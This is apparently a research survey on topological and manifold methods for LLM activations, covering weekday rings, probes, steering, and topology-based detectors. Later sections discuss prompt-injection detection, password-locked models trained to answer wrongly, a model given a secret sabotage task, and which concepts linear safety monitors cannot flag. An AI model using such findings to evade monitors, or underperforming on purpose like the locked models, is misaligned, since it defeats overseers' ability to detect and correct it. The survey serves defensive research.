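An independent reproduction, *belief manifolds and how to steer along them*, confirmed the curves and the steering results. Even with the original code, it could not reproduce the reported level of agreement between probes interpolated between two means and probes trained directly. Sarfati and colleagues also reported that the probes' directions occupied fewer dimensions at the last layer than at the layers just before it. In the reproduction, this drop disappeared with a different optimizer, so the training method caused at least part of it.

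When the mean and the standard deviation vary together, the activations form a curved sheet. A barcode would not show this curvature either, because a sheet without holes has no long H1 or H2 bars. Sarfati and colleagues tried to rebuild the sheet by adding movement along one curve to movement along the other. In the reproduction, this worked near the point where the curves cross but became less accurate towards the corners. The two estimates therefore interact instead of contributing independently to the activations.

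## Searching a language model for shapes nobody specified

Persistent homology should be able to find the weekday and month rings without a list of concepts to look for, because both rings are closed loops. In the most direct attempt so far, Siddharth Setlur computed barcodes for clusters of SAE directions in GPT-2 small, but no cluster contained either ring. Several newer methods do not use homology. Some of them work without labels, but only those that use labelled examples can identify a shape.

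### A ring score for every cluster

Setlur's *Finding Multidimensional Feature Manifolds Using Persistent Homology* follows the search by Engels and colleagues up to the point where they inspected the plots by eye. Setlur wanted to replace that step because nobody can inspect every cluster in a large dictionary, and because a plot of a few components may hide a shape that spans more components.

Setlur took a pretrained SAE and clustered its directions in the same two ways, by spectral clustering into 1,000 clusters and by linking similar directions into a graph. Setlur then reconstructed each cluster's activations from a sample of one million tokens, kept the first 20 principal components and computed the H1 barcode.

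A "ring score" then reduced each barcode to one number. It comes from single-cell biology, where researchers use it to look for cycles in gene activity. The score is high when one bar is much longer than the others. The diameter version divides a bar's length by the width of the whole cloud, so enlarging the cloud does not raise the score. The ratio version divides the bar's death scale by its birth scale.

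| Clustering | Highest diameter score | Highest ratio score | Highest diameter score, time-related clusters | Highest ratio score, time-related clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral | 0.065 | 1.82 | 0.028 | 1.51 |
| Graph | 0.120 | 2.13 | 0.048 | 1.42 |

The text that most activated the time-related clusters mentioned days, months, seasons or times, but none of the clusters consisted of weekday or month names. In one cluster, one direction responded to the comma after the day in phrases like "On Friday, the 16-year", and another responded to numbers in legal citations. Plots of that cluster showed a straight line with a few small loops around it.

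Several of the highest-scoring clusters seemed to reflect a token's position in a document rather than its meaning. One spectral cluster scored well on both measures, and its directions responded mainly to the first letters of documents, such as the "E" in "EUROPEAN J". Setlur asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for a common theme and got the suggestion "Truncated text beginnings". The cluster's barcode had three longer bars instead of one.

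Setlur mainly blames the sampling. One million tokens may be too few, and the same tokens ranked highest for many different directions, probably because there was too little text. The ready-made SAE may also have been unsuitable.

The weekday ring did not appear in any of Setlur's plots, so the search failed before the homology step, since a barcode cannot show a ring that is missing from the point cloud. The result is therefore weak evidence about whether persistent homology would detect the ring in the weekday cluster that Engels and colleagues found. Computing a barcode for that cluster would be an easier test, although weakly active tokens might still fill in the hole.

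The ring score also limits what such a search can find. As Setlur points out, its designers wanted to detect a single dominant loop. An open curve has no long H1 bars, and a torus has two, the second of which would lower its score. The ratio version also ignores size. Three graph clusters had ratio scores of exactly 2.0000 but diameter scores that round to zero.

### Clusters ranked against each other

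Many of the clusters in Setlur's tables have p-values below 0.05, but these are weaker evidence of a ring than such low values would normally be. A p-value should measure how often a score this high would occur in data with no ring. Setlur instead compared each cluster's score with the scores of the clusters in the search, so a p-value of 0.01 means only that about 1% of clusters scored at least as high.

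With this comparison, about 5% of clusters fall below 0.05 whatever shapes they contain. That is about 50 of the 1,000 spectral clusters on each score, whether every cluster is a shapeless blob or a perfect ring.

Every p-value in the tables is a multiple of 1/201, which suggests that Setlur compared each cluster with 200 scores. The smallest possible p-value would then be 0.005, and the five clusters with the highest diameter scores in each table all have this value. A search through 1,000 clusters needs a much stricter threshold, because many clusters will score highly by chance. The usual correction divides 0.05 by 1,000. The resulting threshold, 0.00005, is a hundred times smaller than the smallest p-value that 200 comparisons can produce.

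Setlur calls the p-values "nominal" and the results underwhelming. A better test would resemble the time-shifted controls from the brain recordings. For each cluster, a researcher could generate random clouds with the same number of points and the same spread along each of the 20 components, put them through the same steps, and compare their longest bars with the cluster's.

*Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability* applied a different topological tool, Mapper, to SAE features from GPT-2 small. Mapper covers the data with overlapping groups, then draws a graph with a node for each group and an edge wherever two groups share points. It produced chains and branches of related phrases, including a chain that ran from "attributed to" through "belong to" to "in conjunction with". The post also says that raw weights or activations from language models reveal little without a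 tool such as an SAE.

Mapper produced a circle from weight vectors in the first two layers of VGG16, an image recognition network. These vectors detect gradual changes from light to dark, each in a different direction. The result is encouraging for searches that don't specify a shape in advance, but the researchers had first removed vectors in sparsely populated regions, and the early layers of an image network mostly detect these gradients.

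### Why the brain recordings were easier

Neuroscientists began with much cleaner data because they had already selected the relevant cells, so one or two angles accounted for most of the activity. A language model's activation combines many concepts at once, and unrelated signals were enough to hide the torus in Kang and colleagues' simulated recordings.

The animals also visited nearly every value of the variable. Many concepts in text have only a few values, which limits how long an H1 bar can be. If three values are evenly spaced on a circle, the triangle that fills the loop appears at the same scale as its three edges, so there is no H1 bar. Four evenly spaced values, such as the seasons, give a death scale 1.41 times the birth scale. The ratio is 1.73 for six values, 2.25 for seven, 3.35 for twelve and 6.63 for twenty-four.

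These figures are for perfect rings without noise. They imply that any search requiring a ratio of at least 2 would miss every evenly spaced cycle with fewer than seven values. More text may not help, because it would add more examples of Tuesday and Wednesday, and Gupta and colleagues found little sign that anything fills the gaps between them.

Some steps of the standard pipeline for neural recordings, which He and colleagues' software implements, carry over to language models better than others.

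| Step | Brain recordings | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Select the relevant signals | Electrode placement and maps of each cell's firing | Clusters of SAE directions, which may split a ring or mix several concepts |
| Reduce noise | Smoothing over neighbouring moments | No direct counterpart |
| Reduce dimensions | PCA, with a theoretical reason to keep six components for grid cells | PCA, with no such theory for an unknown concept |
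| Compute the barcode | Same method | Same method |
| Check the bars | Shift each cell's spikes in time | Shuffle the strength of each SAE direction across tokens |
| Assign an angle to each point | Same method | Same method |
| Interpret the angle | Compare it with the animal's movements | Read the text behind each point, in order around the loop |

Smoothing neural activity over time works in a mouse because its head points in nearly the same direction a tenth of a second later. In text, the word after "Tuesday" usually has nothing to do with weekdays, so averaging the activations of neighbouring tokens would mix the weekday ring with unrelated concepts.

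Shifting a cell's spikes is a natural way to break its links with other cells because each cell is a separate physical unit. The individual coordinates of a language model activation are arbitrary, so the shuffled control must use SAE directions instead.

Later studies have applied persistent homology to larger language models, but for other purposes. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) computes barcodes for the concept vectors of five hierarchical domains in Llama 3.1 8B, including organisms and people, and measures how far the bars of one domain would have to move to match those of another. The researchers chose the domains beforehand and wanted to find out whether they share an internal organisation. *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology* (2026) follows the pieces and loops in whole clouds of activations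 without linking any loop to a concept. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues did identify particular shapes, but in small networks where theory had already narrowed the candidates to a disc, a ring or a torus.

### Giving a loop a name

After a search finds a loop, a researcher still has to work out what it represents. *Selecting Interpretable Circular Coordinates from Data* (Grande and Meilă, 2026) introduces CIRCOL, an algorithm that automates this step. The researcher supplies a list of candidate angles, such as the hour of the day or the direction an animal faces, with a value for every data point. CIRCOL then finds the candidates that best explain the H1 bars.

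It starts from the smoothed cocycle α of a bar, which gives the fraction of a turn made along each edge. For each candidate, it calculates how much the angle changes along the same edge, going the short way round, and calls this ω. For a single loop, the match between the two is

p = Σ w(e)α(e)ω(e) / Σ w(e)α(e)²

The sums run over all edges e, and the weights w(e) correct for crowded parts of the cloud. p is approximately the number of times the candidate winds around in one trip around the loop.

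Suppose the seven weekdays lie evenly spaced on a ring, and we use a scale where only neighbouring days connect. Then α is 1/7 on every edge. If the candidate angle follows the calendar, ω is also 1/7 on every edge, so p is 1. If the angle goes round twice a week, p is 2. If it orders the days alphabetically around the circle, its forward and backward steps cancel and p is 0.

CIRCOL also gives each candidate a score, Σ w(e)ω(e)², which is low if the angle changes smoothly. The angle that goes round twice scores four times as high as the calendar angle, and the alphabetical one about 4.6 times as high. When there are several loops, CIRCOL goes through the candidates from lowest score to highest and keeps each one that adds a new combination of windings, until the kept candidates account for all the loops.

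Grande and Meilă first tested CIRCOL on a noisy circle and a torus, where it picked the correct angles over faster, distorted and random ones. They then applied it to simulated molecules, whose parts rotate around chemical bonds. In ethanol, it found two loops and matched each to a different rotation from a long list of possibilities.

The third test used head-direction cells from a mouse's postsubiculum. When the list included the measured head direction, CIRCOL gave it a p close to 1. Grande and Meilă then removed the measured angle and chose seven cells whose preferred directions covered the circle. Each of the 360 possible circular orders of the cells gave one candidate angle. CIRCOL selected the correct order, but the recording came from cells that researchers had already identified as head-direction cells.

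The list can also help reject false loops. Grande and Meilă prove that every valid candidate has a p of zero on a hole that comes only from imperfect sampling and would close up in the true shape. A real loop will also have no match if the right angle is missing from the list, so the lack of a match doesn't prove that a loop is false.

CIRCOL still depends on a strong H1 bar, and computing barcodes takes too much computation for very large clouds. The theory assumes points without noise, and its guarantee applies only as both the sample and the number of neighbours per point grow without limit. Grande and Meilă did not test CIRCOL on a language model. It could quickly check a loop found there against a list of hundreds of familiar cycles, but it could not identify a concept missing from the list. At most, it could flag a strong loop that no candidate explains.

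### Testing shapes against labels

With labelled data, a researcher can look for a shape directly, without a barcode. In *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025) compare several possible shapes and choose the one that fits best.

Suppose each activation xᵢ comes with a label yᵢ, such as a date. Each candidate shape implies a distance d(yᵢ, yⱼ) between any two labels. On a ring, 31 December and 1 January are close together, while on a line they are at opposite ends. Supervised multi-dimensional scaling (SMDS) looks for a linear map W, usually to three dimensions, that reproduces these distances by minimising

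Σ (‖W(xᵢ − xⱼ)‖² − d(yᵢ, yⱼ)²)²

over all pairs. It then measures the error on new activations. Tiblias and colleagues compared seven kinds of distance, covering lines, semicircles, rings and separate clusters, with logarithmic versions of the line and semicircle.

Each prompt described three people doing something at different times, then asked a question about one of them. In five instruction-tuned models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, a ring was the best fit for dates. The shape also depended on the question. When the question was who was born in spring, the activations at the end of the prompt formed clusters instead of a ring, although the dates were the same.

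SMDS also located parts of the activations that the model uses. In Llama 3.2 3B, adding noise to the subspace found by SMDS lowered accuracy, even when that subspace had only two dimensions. The same noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. These results don't show that the model's accuracy depends on the shape inside the subspace.

A flexible linear map could impose a shape on almost any data, so controls are important. When Tiblias and colleagues shuffled the labels for durations, the fit to a line became much worse. Telling one shape from another was harder, because the scores were often so close that the researchers needed 500 resamplings to rank the candidates. They suggest that a model might have several equally valid shapes for the same concept. Their evidence for logarithmic spacing is uncertain, because they had spaced their labels logarithmically.

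SMDS needs labels and a list of candidate shapes, and Tiblias and colleagues say plainly that it tests hypotheses rather than discovering new structures.

The Manifold Probe, which Modell (2026) introduced in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, needs labels too, but can learn the shape from the data. An ordinary linear probe tries to predict a fixed quantity, such as a song's release year z. The Manifold Probe also chooses which function of the year to predict. It looks for a function f, a direction w and an offset b that minimise

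Σ (f(zᵢ) − w·xᵢ − b)²

with penalties for large weights and for functions that bend too sharply. The function must also have a mean of zero and a variance of one, which rules out the useless answer that f is zero everywhere. The probe then finds a second function, uncorrelated with the first, and so on. For a perfect ring, the first two would be equivalent to the sine and cosine of the angle.

A second regression finds the direction uₖ along which the activations change with each function fₖ. Together they give the curve

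φ(z) = u₁f₁(z) + u₂f₂(z) + … + u_d f_d(z)

This separates the concept from everything else in the activation if the model adds the two together and the other content does not depend on z. The second condition can fail in real data, for example if older songs in the sample tend to belong to different genres than newer ones.

Modell applied the probe to Llama 2 7B, using 29,503 songs, films and books from 1950 to 2020 and 17,381 places in the United States. Modell trained it on half of each set. The first function for time was close to the year itself, so an ordinary probe would have found it. The later functions added detail. After a rotation that made them easier to interpret, they picked out individual decades, and many of the functions for places picked out individual states.

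To test whether the model uses the time curve, Modell added 100 × φ(z) to the activation at the end of a work's title and asked the model for the work's release year. Across 1,400 works, this made answers within two years of the target z more likely. The effect was strongest around layers 8 and 14, was gone by layer 20, and varied a lot with the target year. The model still answered with a year about as often as before, except when steered towards the 1950s.

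The probe needs many more examples than the activation has dimensions. Modell estimates that this could mean tens of thousands of examples for the newest models. Few concepts have that many labelled examples, so a researcher may have to reduce the dimensions with PCA first.

### Mapping activations without labels

Two other methods divide a model's activations into regions without being given any concepts. Mixtures of factor analysers, which Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) applied to language models in *From Directions to Regions*, describe the cloud as a large number of overlapping, flattened blobs. An activation in region k has the form

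x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

where μₖ is the centre of the region, the columns of Wₖ are its main directions of variation, z gives the position along them, and ε is noise. Many small flat regions can together cover a curved shape, much as flat tiles can cover a dome.

Shafran and colleagues trained mixtures with 1,000, 8,000 and 32,000 regions on 100 million activations each, from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. They allowed ten directions per region. Some regions covered a single word, such as "National", in different contexts, while others covered a broad theme such as film genres. Related regions were often close together. Among 670 regions, 61% shared a theme with at least one of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three. One neighbourhood covered emotions, with separate regions for happiness and surprise.

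The regions were useful for locating and changing concepts. The mixtures beat SAEs on all eight tests of whether a method can find the part of an activation that controls an answer, though a supervised method did better on six. When Shafran and colleagues steered towards the centres of regions, the median score was about twice that of SAEs in Gemma and a third higher in Llama, although one Llama layer was an exception.

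None of this shows whether a group of regions forms a ring, a line or a blob. Applying persistent homology to the regions' centres could help, because each centre averages many activations and so is much less noisy than a single one, and nobody has to label the activations. But if each weekday had its own region, the ring would consist of only seven centres among thousands. If one region covered all the weekdays, the ring would lie inside that region and the centres would not show it.

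In *Beyond Linear Concepts*, Specht, Krey and colleagues (2026) adapted the NLMCD method from image models to language models. For each layer, they took the activations of 100,000 tokens, scaled each to length one, and reduced them to 50 dimensions with UMAP, which tries to keep neighbouring points together. The clustering algorithm HDBSCAN then found dense groups and left the remaining tokens unassigned.

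Across nine models, the groups contained a median of 45% of the tokens. The share fell from about 65% in early layers to 40% in late ones, and the groups were less clearly separated than in image models. Specht and colleagues call the groups "concept manifolds", but the method does not determine what shape the groups have. The researchers also used the groups to compare layers and models, and found that different sizes of Qwen3 organised concepts in similar ways, while Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 matched only weakly.

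NLMCD would also struggle with rare concepts. Each group must contain at least 50 tokens, so a weekday that appears fewer than 50 times cannot form its own group. Adding text is a hard fix because the clustering step is too slow for samples much larger than 100,000 tokens.

### Steering with the recovered shapes

*MAXBENCH* (Appapogu, Behrens and colleagues, 2026) compares ten methods on six concepts, including animals, countries and weekdays, using a test that does not depend on the type of shape. The test draws random points from the shape a method has recovered, moves the model's activation towards each point, and lets the model answer an ordinary prompt. Another language model judges the answers. The final score, from 0 to 2, is high only if the answers mention the concept, cover many examples of it, read fluently and still follow the prompt.

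The table gives the weekday scores for three of the four models. The curve is the same kind Wurgaft and colleagues fitted through each day's average activation.

| Method | Gemma 3 27B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 3.5 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.87 | 1.86 | 1.80 |
| Closed curve through all seven days | 1.93 | 1.71 | 1.73 |
| Curve with some days left out | 1.84 | 1.69 | 1.64 |
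| Flat subspace from factor analysis | 1.84 | 1.80 | 1.72 |
| One region from a mixture of factor analysers | 1.51 | 0.32 | 1.55 |
| Several SAE directions | 1.31 | 1.40 | 0.54 |
| Single difference of averages | 1.33 | 1.39 | 0.55 |

The curve did best on Gemma. On Llama, prompting did best, and a flat subspace also beat the curve. The mixture's poor result on Llama may be partly due to the test, which used only one region per concept, whereas Shafran and colleagues found that concepts often span several.

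The good scores for flat subspaces also show a limitation of the benchmark. Random points from a flat subspace can fall in the middle of the ring or far outside it, yet they still produced varied and fluent answers about weekdays. A method can therefore score well without recovering the ring, so these scores are weak evidence about the true shape.

The benchmark also shows that methods counted as unsupervised still need help from the researcher. Factor analysis and PCA do not need labels for the day each activation represents, but the researcher has to collect sentences about weekdays first. SAEs and mixtures of factor analysers learn from general text, but the researcher needs examples with and without weekdays to pick out the relevant directions or region. Fitting the curve requires a label for every activation and the correct order of the days.

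## Persistent homology of whole activation clouds under attack and fine-tuning

Persistent homology can also summarise a whole cloud of activations from many prompts, rather than the shape of any one concept. Researchers compare barcodes for activations from normal prompts with those from prompts containing an attack, or compare barcodes for one model at different stages of fine-tuning. These barcodes often differ clearly, but much of the difference seems to come from how far apart the activations are, which simpler measurements can also detect.

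### Turning a barcode into 41 numbers

In *The Shape of Adversarial Influence*, Fay, García-Redondo and colleagues (2025) compared normal and adversarial activations in six models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters. Their main test was prompt injection, in which an attacker puts instructions in a document that the model reads. They used more than 62,000 inputs, some clean and some with an injected instruction. They also fine-tuned Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B to answer questions wrongly unless the prompt contained a password. They call these models "locked" without the password and "elicited" with it.

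Each point in their clouds is the activation at the last token of one input. At each of five layers, they drew 64 random batches of 4,096 normal activations and 64 batches of adversarial ones, then computed the H0 and H1 bars of every batch.

Barcodes contain varying numbers of bars, so they cannot go straight into an ordinary classifier. Fay and colleagues reduced each barcode to 41 statistics. They took the mean, standard deviation, minimum, maximum and three quartiles of five quantities: the H0 deaths, and the births, deaths, lengths and birth-to-death ratios of the H1 bars. The other six statistics are the number of bars, their total length and their entropy, each for H0 and H1. If bar i has length ℓᵢ, the entropy is

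E = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ = ℓᵢ / Σ ℓⱼ

Entropy is highest when all the bars have the same length, and low when a few long bars dominate.

The researchers dropped any statistic that correlated strongly with one they had already kept. For Mistral under prompt injection, this left four to nine statistics per layer. They then trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, to separate normal batches from adversarial ones. It classified every test batch correctly at each of the five layers in all six models.

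### What "topological compression" means

Under prompt injection, the mean H0 death usually rose, the number of loops fell, and the remaining loops lasted longer. Fay and colleagues call this pattern topological compression. The name is slightly misleading because the activations move further apart, even though the barcode becomes simpler.

Mean H0 death rose in all six models. The number of loops fell consistently in four of them. In Llama 3 70B it rose at some layers and fell at others, and in Phi-3-mini it fell at most layers but rose at the last. The table shows how the H1 bars changed at the last layer in three of the models, with the locked state counted as adversarial.

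| Adversarial minus normal, last layer | Mean birth | Mean death | Mean length | Number of loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, prompt injection | +18.3 | +18.9 | +0.59 | −192 |
| Mistral 7B, prompt injection | +14.7 | +15.1 | +0.32 | −166 |
| Phi-3-mini, prompt injection | +1.0 | +1.1 | +0.04 | +136 |
| Llama 3 8B, locked | +1.0 | +1.0 | +0.07 | −28 |
| Mistral 7B, locked | −14.6 | −15.3 | −0.65 | −9 |

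The two fine-tuned models moved in opposite directions, yet the classifiers separated locked from elicited batches perfectly in both. Fay and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each model and layer, so each could learn the direction for its own model. Perfect accuracy shows that the two conditions differ, but not that attacks have the same effect on every model.

### Spread instead of holes

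If an attack doubled the distance between every pair of activations, every birth, death and bar length would double, but the number of loops, the entropy and the birth-to-death ratios would stay the same. In every row of the table, births and deaths moved by nearly the same amount, and the change in length was at most about 7% of the change in death. We would expect this if the main change were in the cloud's overall spread.

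The mean H0 death, the most informative statistic in the prompt injection tests, can be computed without persistent homology. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) proves that the edges that end the H0 bars form the minimum spanning tree, the network of smallest total length that connects all the points. The mean H0 death is therefore the average edge length in this tree. For the seven evenly spaced points on a circle, the tree has six edges of length 0.87, and removing the edge that closes the loop would not change them.

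The number of loops does not depend on overall scale, so a change in scale cannot explain a fall in that number. The fall still need not mean that a meaningful hole has disappeared. Most of the loops that Fay and colleagues counted are probably small and due to the chance positions of the points, and clustering or uneven density can change their number. In one smaller test of clean inputs at layer 16 of Mistral, the median birth was 69.4 and the median death 71.6, a ratio of only 1.03, about as low as for the noisy ring in 4,096 dimensions.

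Short bars can still carry useful information. Bubenik, Hull and colleagues (2019) proved in *Persistent homology detects curvature* that barcodes can reveal the curvature of the disc the points were sampled from, and they attribute this to the short bars. But a classifier that relies on short bars measures the cloud's local geometry, so it would be wrong to describe its result as a change in the cloud's holes.

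Fay and colleagues also measured simpler properties. They subtracted a baseline activation from each input's activation, then calculated the average cosine distance between the resulting differences. In the deeper layers, this distance was usually larger under attack, although in Llama 3 70B it was smaller in the middle layers. They also measured how evenly each point's 30 nearest neighbours were spread in direction. In the middle layers, the spread was more even than for clean inputs when the model carried out or ignored the attack, and less even when it refused.

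These results suggest that a simpler distance statistic might work as well as the barcodes, but Fay and colleagues did not train a classifier on the average distance within each batch. *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) notes that methods based on distances between embeddings can already be almost perfectly accurate on simple, hand-written jailbreaks.

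The spread might also come from more varied subject matter rather than the attack itself, because inputs with an injected instruction contain an extra task, often from a benchmark of harmful requests. Adding a range of harmless instructions to the clean inputs would help separate these explanations.

### Comparing batches with single activations

Fay and colleagues compared their barcode classifier with linear classifiers that read one activation at a time. They trained the linear classifiers on 1,000 clean and 1,000 attacked inputs to Mistral. The barcode classifier was 100% accurate at all five layers. The best linear classifier, linear discriminant analysis, was 99.5% accurate at the first layer and 100% accurate at the other four. Logistic regression was 87% accurate at the first layer and at least 99.5% accurate at the others.

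This comparison strongly favours the barcodes, because each one summarises 4,096 activations that all come from the same condition. If some measurement were a tenth of a standard deviation higher under attack, a threshold on it would classify single activations correctly only 52% of the time, but a threshold on its average over batches of 4,096 independent activations would be correct 99.9% of the time. A fair baseline would give a simple classifier the same batches.

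The test batches also overlapped heavily with the training batches. Sixty-four batches of 4,096 contain 262,144 activations, more than four times the number of inputs in the collection. If the batches were random draws, at least 95% of the activations in a typical test batch also appeared in a training batch. But in Mistral's later layers, as few as 30 batches of 100 activations per condition were enough for perfect classification. Such small batches overlap much less, so overlap probably does not explain the result there.

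The researchers also tried attacks from a public competition, including some designed to evade a detector based on activations. The clean cloud had 12 loops and the attacked cloud had four. But the clean cloud also had more distinct points, with 64 H0 bars against 50, and a smaller cloud usually has fewer loops. The mean H0 death also fell, contrary to the usual pattern, although the median rose. This test is therefore weak evidence that the method withstands attacks designed to avoid detection.

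### Following the barcodes through fine-tuning

In *Tracking Representation Dynamics in Large Language Models with Persistent Homology*, Malhotra, Ambadkar and colleagues used a similar set of 41 statistics to study how models change during fine-tuning. Anthea Monod of Imperial College London worked on this study and the one by Fay and colleagues. The researchers fine-tuned each of four models, with between 1 and 7 billion parameters, separately on examples of helpful answers, harmless answers and a mixture of both. At each saved checkpoint, they ran the model on the same prompts and computed barcodes from clouds of 250 last-token activations.

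To measure how much the loops changed between checkpoints, they used the Wasserstein distance. This pairs the bars of one barcode with those of the next so that the total mismatch is as small as possible, and bars without a partner count as having shrunk to nothing. If vₜ is the distance covered in step t of T, the share of the change that happens early is

C = (v₁ + … + v_{T/3}) / (v₁ + … + v_T)

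In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and training data, this share was significantly larger than when Malhotra and colleagues shuffled the order of the checkpoints. When they saved the models every five steps, they saw a brief burst of change that peaked near step 20 in Gemma 3 1B and by step 10 in Mistral 7B. Repeated runs of three of the models gave almost the same curves.

This is good evidence that fine-tuning rearranges activations early, but the burst is not specific to loops. Malhotra and colleagues checked this by tracking the movement of the cloud's centre, its total variance and the average distance between points. All three showed the same early burst, so any one of them would have been enough to support the main finding.

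The simpler measures soon returned to their usual levels, while the H1 distance stayed higher for longer. Malhotra and colleagues take this as evidence that persistent homology detects changes that the simpler measures miss. It may, but the Wasserstein distance adds up changes in many short bars, and even small movements of the points can alter those bars. Comparing barcodes from different samples of prompts at the same checkpoint would show how large the distance can be when the model has not changed.

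These short bars are common even in random points. In the control, a shapeless Gaussian cloud with as many points and dimensions as the samples had about 238 loops. Its H0 entropy was 5.07, close to the values for the fine-tuned models. Each sample had 160 points and therefore 159 finite H0 bars, so the highest possible entropy is ln 159, or 5.07. An entropy this high means only that the edges of the minimum spanning tree have nearly equal lengths, as they tend to in high dimensions. Malhotra and colleagues conclude that single statistics of this kind are not informative enough and that researchers should look at how all 41 change together.

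The evidence that different training data leave different signatures is weaker. By the end of training, a few H1 statistics differed clearly between objectives, but each model had only one full run per objective. In the repeated runs, which covered only the early burst, a permutation test found no significant difference between the objectives (p between 0.92 and 0.998). Malhotra and colleagues also found that treating overlapping samples of one cloud as independent greatly exaggerates statistical significance, so they averaged the samples before testing.

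A monitor based on these statistics and calibrated before ordinary fine-tuning could also raise a false alarm or miss an attack afterward. Fine-tuning lowered the H0 entropy in the three models that had not been instruction-tuned and raised it in Phi-3-mini, which had. The barcodes of the first three changed even though those models still refused only 2 to 3% of harmful prompts.

### Loops across layers and within sentences

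Zigzag persistence tracks holes across layers rather than across scales. In *Persistent Topological Features in Large Language Models*, Gardinazzi, Viswanathan and colleagues (2024) joined each prompt's last-token activation to its four nearest neighbours at every layer, then tracked which loops survived in adjacent layers. In all four main models, loops that first appeared in the middle layers tended to last longest, which suggests that prompts keep relatively stable neighbours from there on.

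Expanding the whole cloud uniformly would not affect this result, because each point would keep the same neighbours, but clustering and density could. Gardinazzi and colleagues also used zigzag persistence to choose which layers to remove from a model. Simpler measures of layer similarity worked better on some benchmarks and worse on others.

Fitz, Romero and Schneider (2024), in *Hidden Holes*, treated the tokens of a single sentence as a cloud and combined its holes into one number, which they call perforation:

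φ = β₁ log 2 + β₂ log 3 + β₃ log 5 + …

Here βₖ is the number of k-dimensional holes, and the numbers inside the logarithms are the primes in order. A torus, with two loops and one cavity, has a perforation of about 2.5. During training, perforation rose to the mid-teens in LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one token at a time, but fell below 2 in the small transformer tested.

Perforation stayed near zero in LSTMs trained on random words in sentences of the same lengths, so sentence length does not explain the rise. But this control does not distinguish holes from clustering. A transformer with low perforation could still represent weekdays in a ring, because few sentences name enough days to trace one.

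### What a barcode monitor could and could not report

A monitor like the one Fay and colleagues tested needs a batch of activations and can only flag a whole batch as unusual. Their batches were entirely normal or entirely adversarial. In real use, a few attacks might be scattered among thousands of ordinary requests and would barely change the average H0 death. Even if the monitor flagged the batch, someone would still have to find the responsible prompt. Computing each barcode of 4,096 activations also took about 37 seconds on a data-centre GPU, although smaller batches would be faster.

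A single input is enough to compute a barcode. Fay and colleagues plotted the value of every coordinate at one layer against its value at the next, which turns one input into thousands of points on a plane. The total length of the H1 bars differed on average between clean and attacked inputs, and this difference disappeared when they shuffled the coordinates. They reported averages over 1,000 inputs of each kind, so it is unclear how accurately this method could flag a single input. *TIPS* (2026) also avoids the need for a batch, by using the activations of all the tokens in one question.

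None of these barcodes shows which concept changed. Fay and colleagues did not try to interpret the loops they counted, and many of the loops probably have no meaning. A weekday ring could vanish from the model without visibly changing a barcode computed from thousands of unrelated prompts, while a change in the mix of subjects in the prompts could alter the barcode considerably. A linear probe on single activations at least tests for a property that someone has named.

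Kapulkin and Kershaw (2026), in *Reasoning is topologically simple*, make holes easier to interpret by using a model's written reasoning instead of its activations. They connect words that occur in the same sentence, so a loop represents words that the text has used in pairs but not yet brought together. Their score is the total length of the loops divided by the average for shuffled text, which controls for the text's length and vocabulary. When they asked a DeepSeek model to carry out a secret sabotage task alongside its normal one, the score was higher than for the normal task alone in 19 of 26 environments. The score would be too unreliable to use as a monitor by itself, and a harmless second task might also raise it.

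## What a linear safety monitor misses on a curved representation

A linear monitor can flag any unbroken run of positions on a flat ring, such as the weekend on a ring of the days of the week, but not a scattered set such as Monday, Wednesday and Friday. If the ring also bends into further dimensions, the monitor may be able to flag scattered sets too. In tests on harmful requests and deception, nonlinear probes have mostly beaten linear ones by small margins, and the large failures came mainly from training data that did not match the test data. Nobody has yet shown that a concept used in safety monitoring lies on a ring or a torus.

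### One arc on a flat ring

On a flat ring, a linear probe flags the positions where its score is positive. At the angle θ, the score is

w·x(θ) + b = A cos(θ − φ) + B

where A and φ depend on how w lies relative to the plane, and B is a constant. A cosine rises and falls once per turn, so the flagged positions form a single arc centred on φ. Changing the direction of w moves the arc around the ring, and changing b makes it wider or narrower.

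A linear monitor for weekend days should use the direction midway between Saturday and Sunday. If the seven days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius one, Saturday and Sunday score 0.90, Friday and Monday score 0.22, and the other three days score below zero. Any threshold between 0.22 and 0.90 therefore separates the weekend from the weekdays.

There are 128 ways to divide seven days into flagged and unflagged. On a flat ring, a linear probe can produce 44 of them: the 42 runs of one to six consecutive days, plus flagging every day or none. Monday, Wednesday and Friday form three separate arcs, so no linear probe can flag only those three days. It can classify at most five of the seven days correctly, for example by flagging Monday through Friday.

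### What higher harmonics add

Higher harmonics, like those in the ring of months, bend a loop out of its plane. If a representation has harmonics up to order K, a linear probe's score is

f(θ) = a₀ + Σ (aₖ cos kθ + bₖ sin kθ), with k from 1 to K

To count the zeros of the score f, let z = e^(iθ). Each cosine and sine in f is a combination of zᵏ and z⁻ᵏ, so multiplying f by z^K gives a polynomial in z of degree at most 2K, which has at most 2K zeros. The score crosses zero at both ends of each flagged arc, so the probe can flag at most K separate arcs. It can flag any set of up to K arcs, because a product of 2K factors of the form sin((θ − θⱼ)/2) is a score of this kind with zeros wherever we choose.

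| Highest harmonic | Dimensions | Most arcs | Divisions of the week a linear probe can produce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 44 of 128 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 114 of 128 |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 128 of 128 |

A flat boundary can separate Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the other days only if the representation includes the third harmonic. The first three harmonics have two dimensions each, six in total. In six dimensions, the seven days are like the corners of a triangle in a plane or of a triangular pyramid in ordinary space, so a flat boundary can separate any group of days from the rest.

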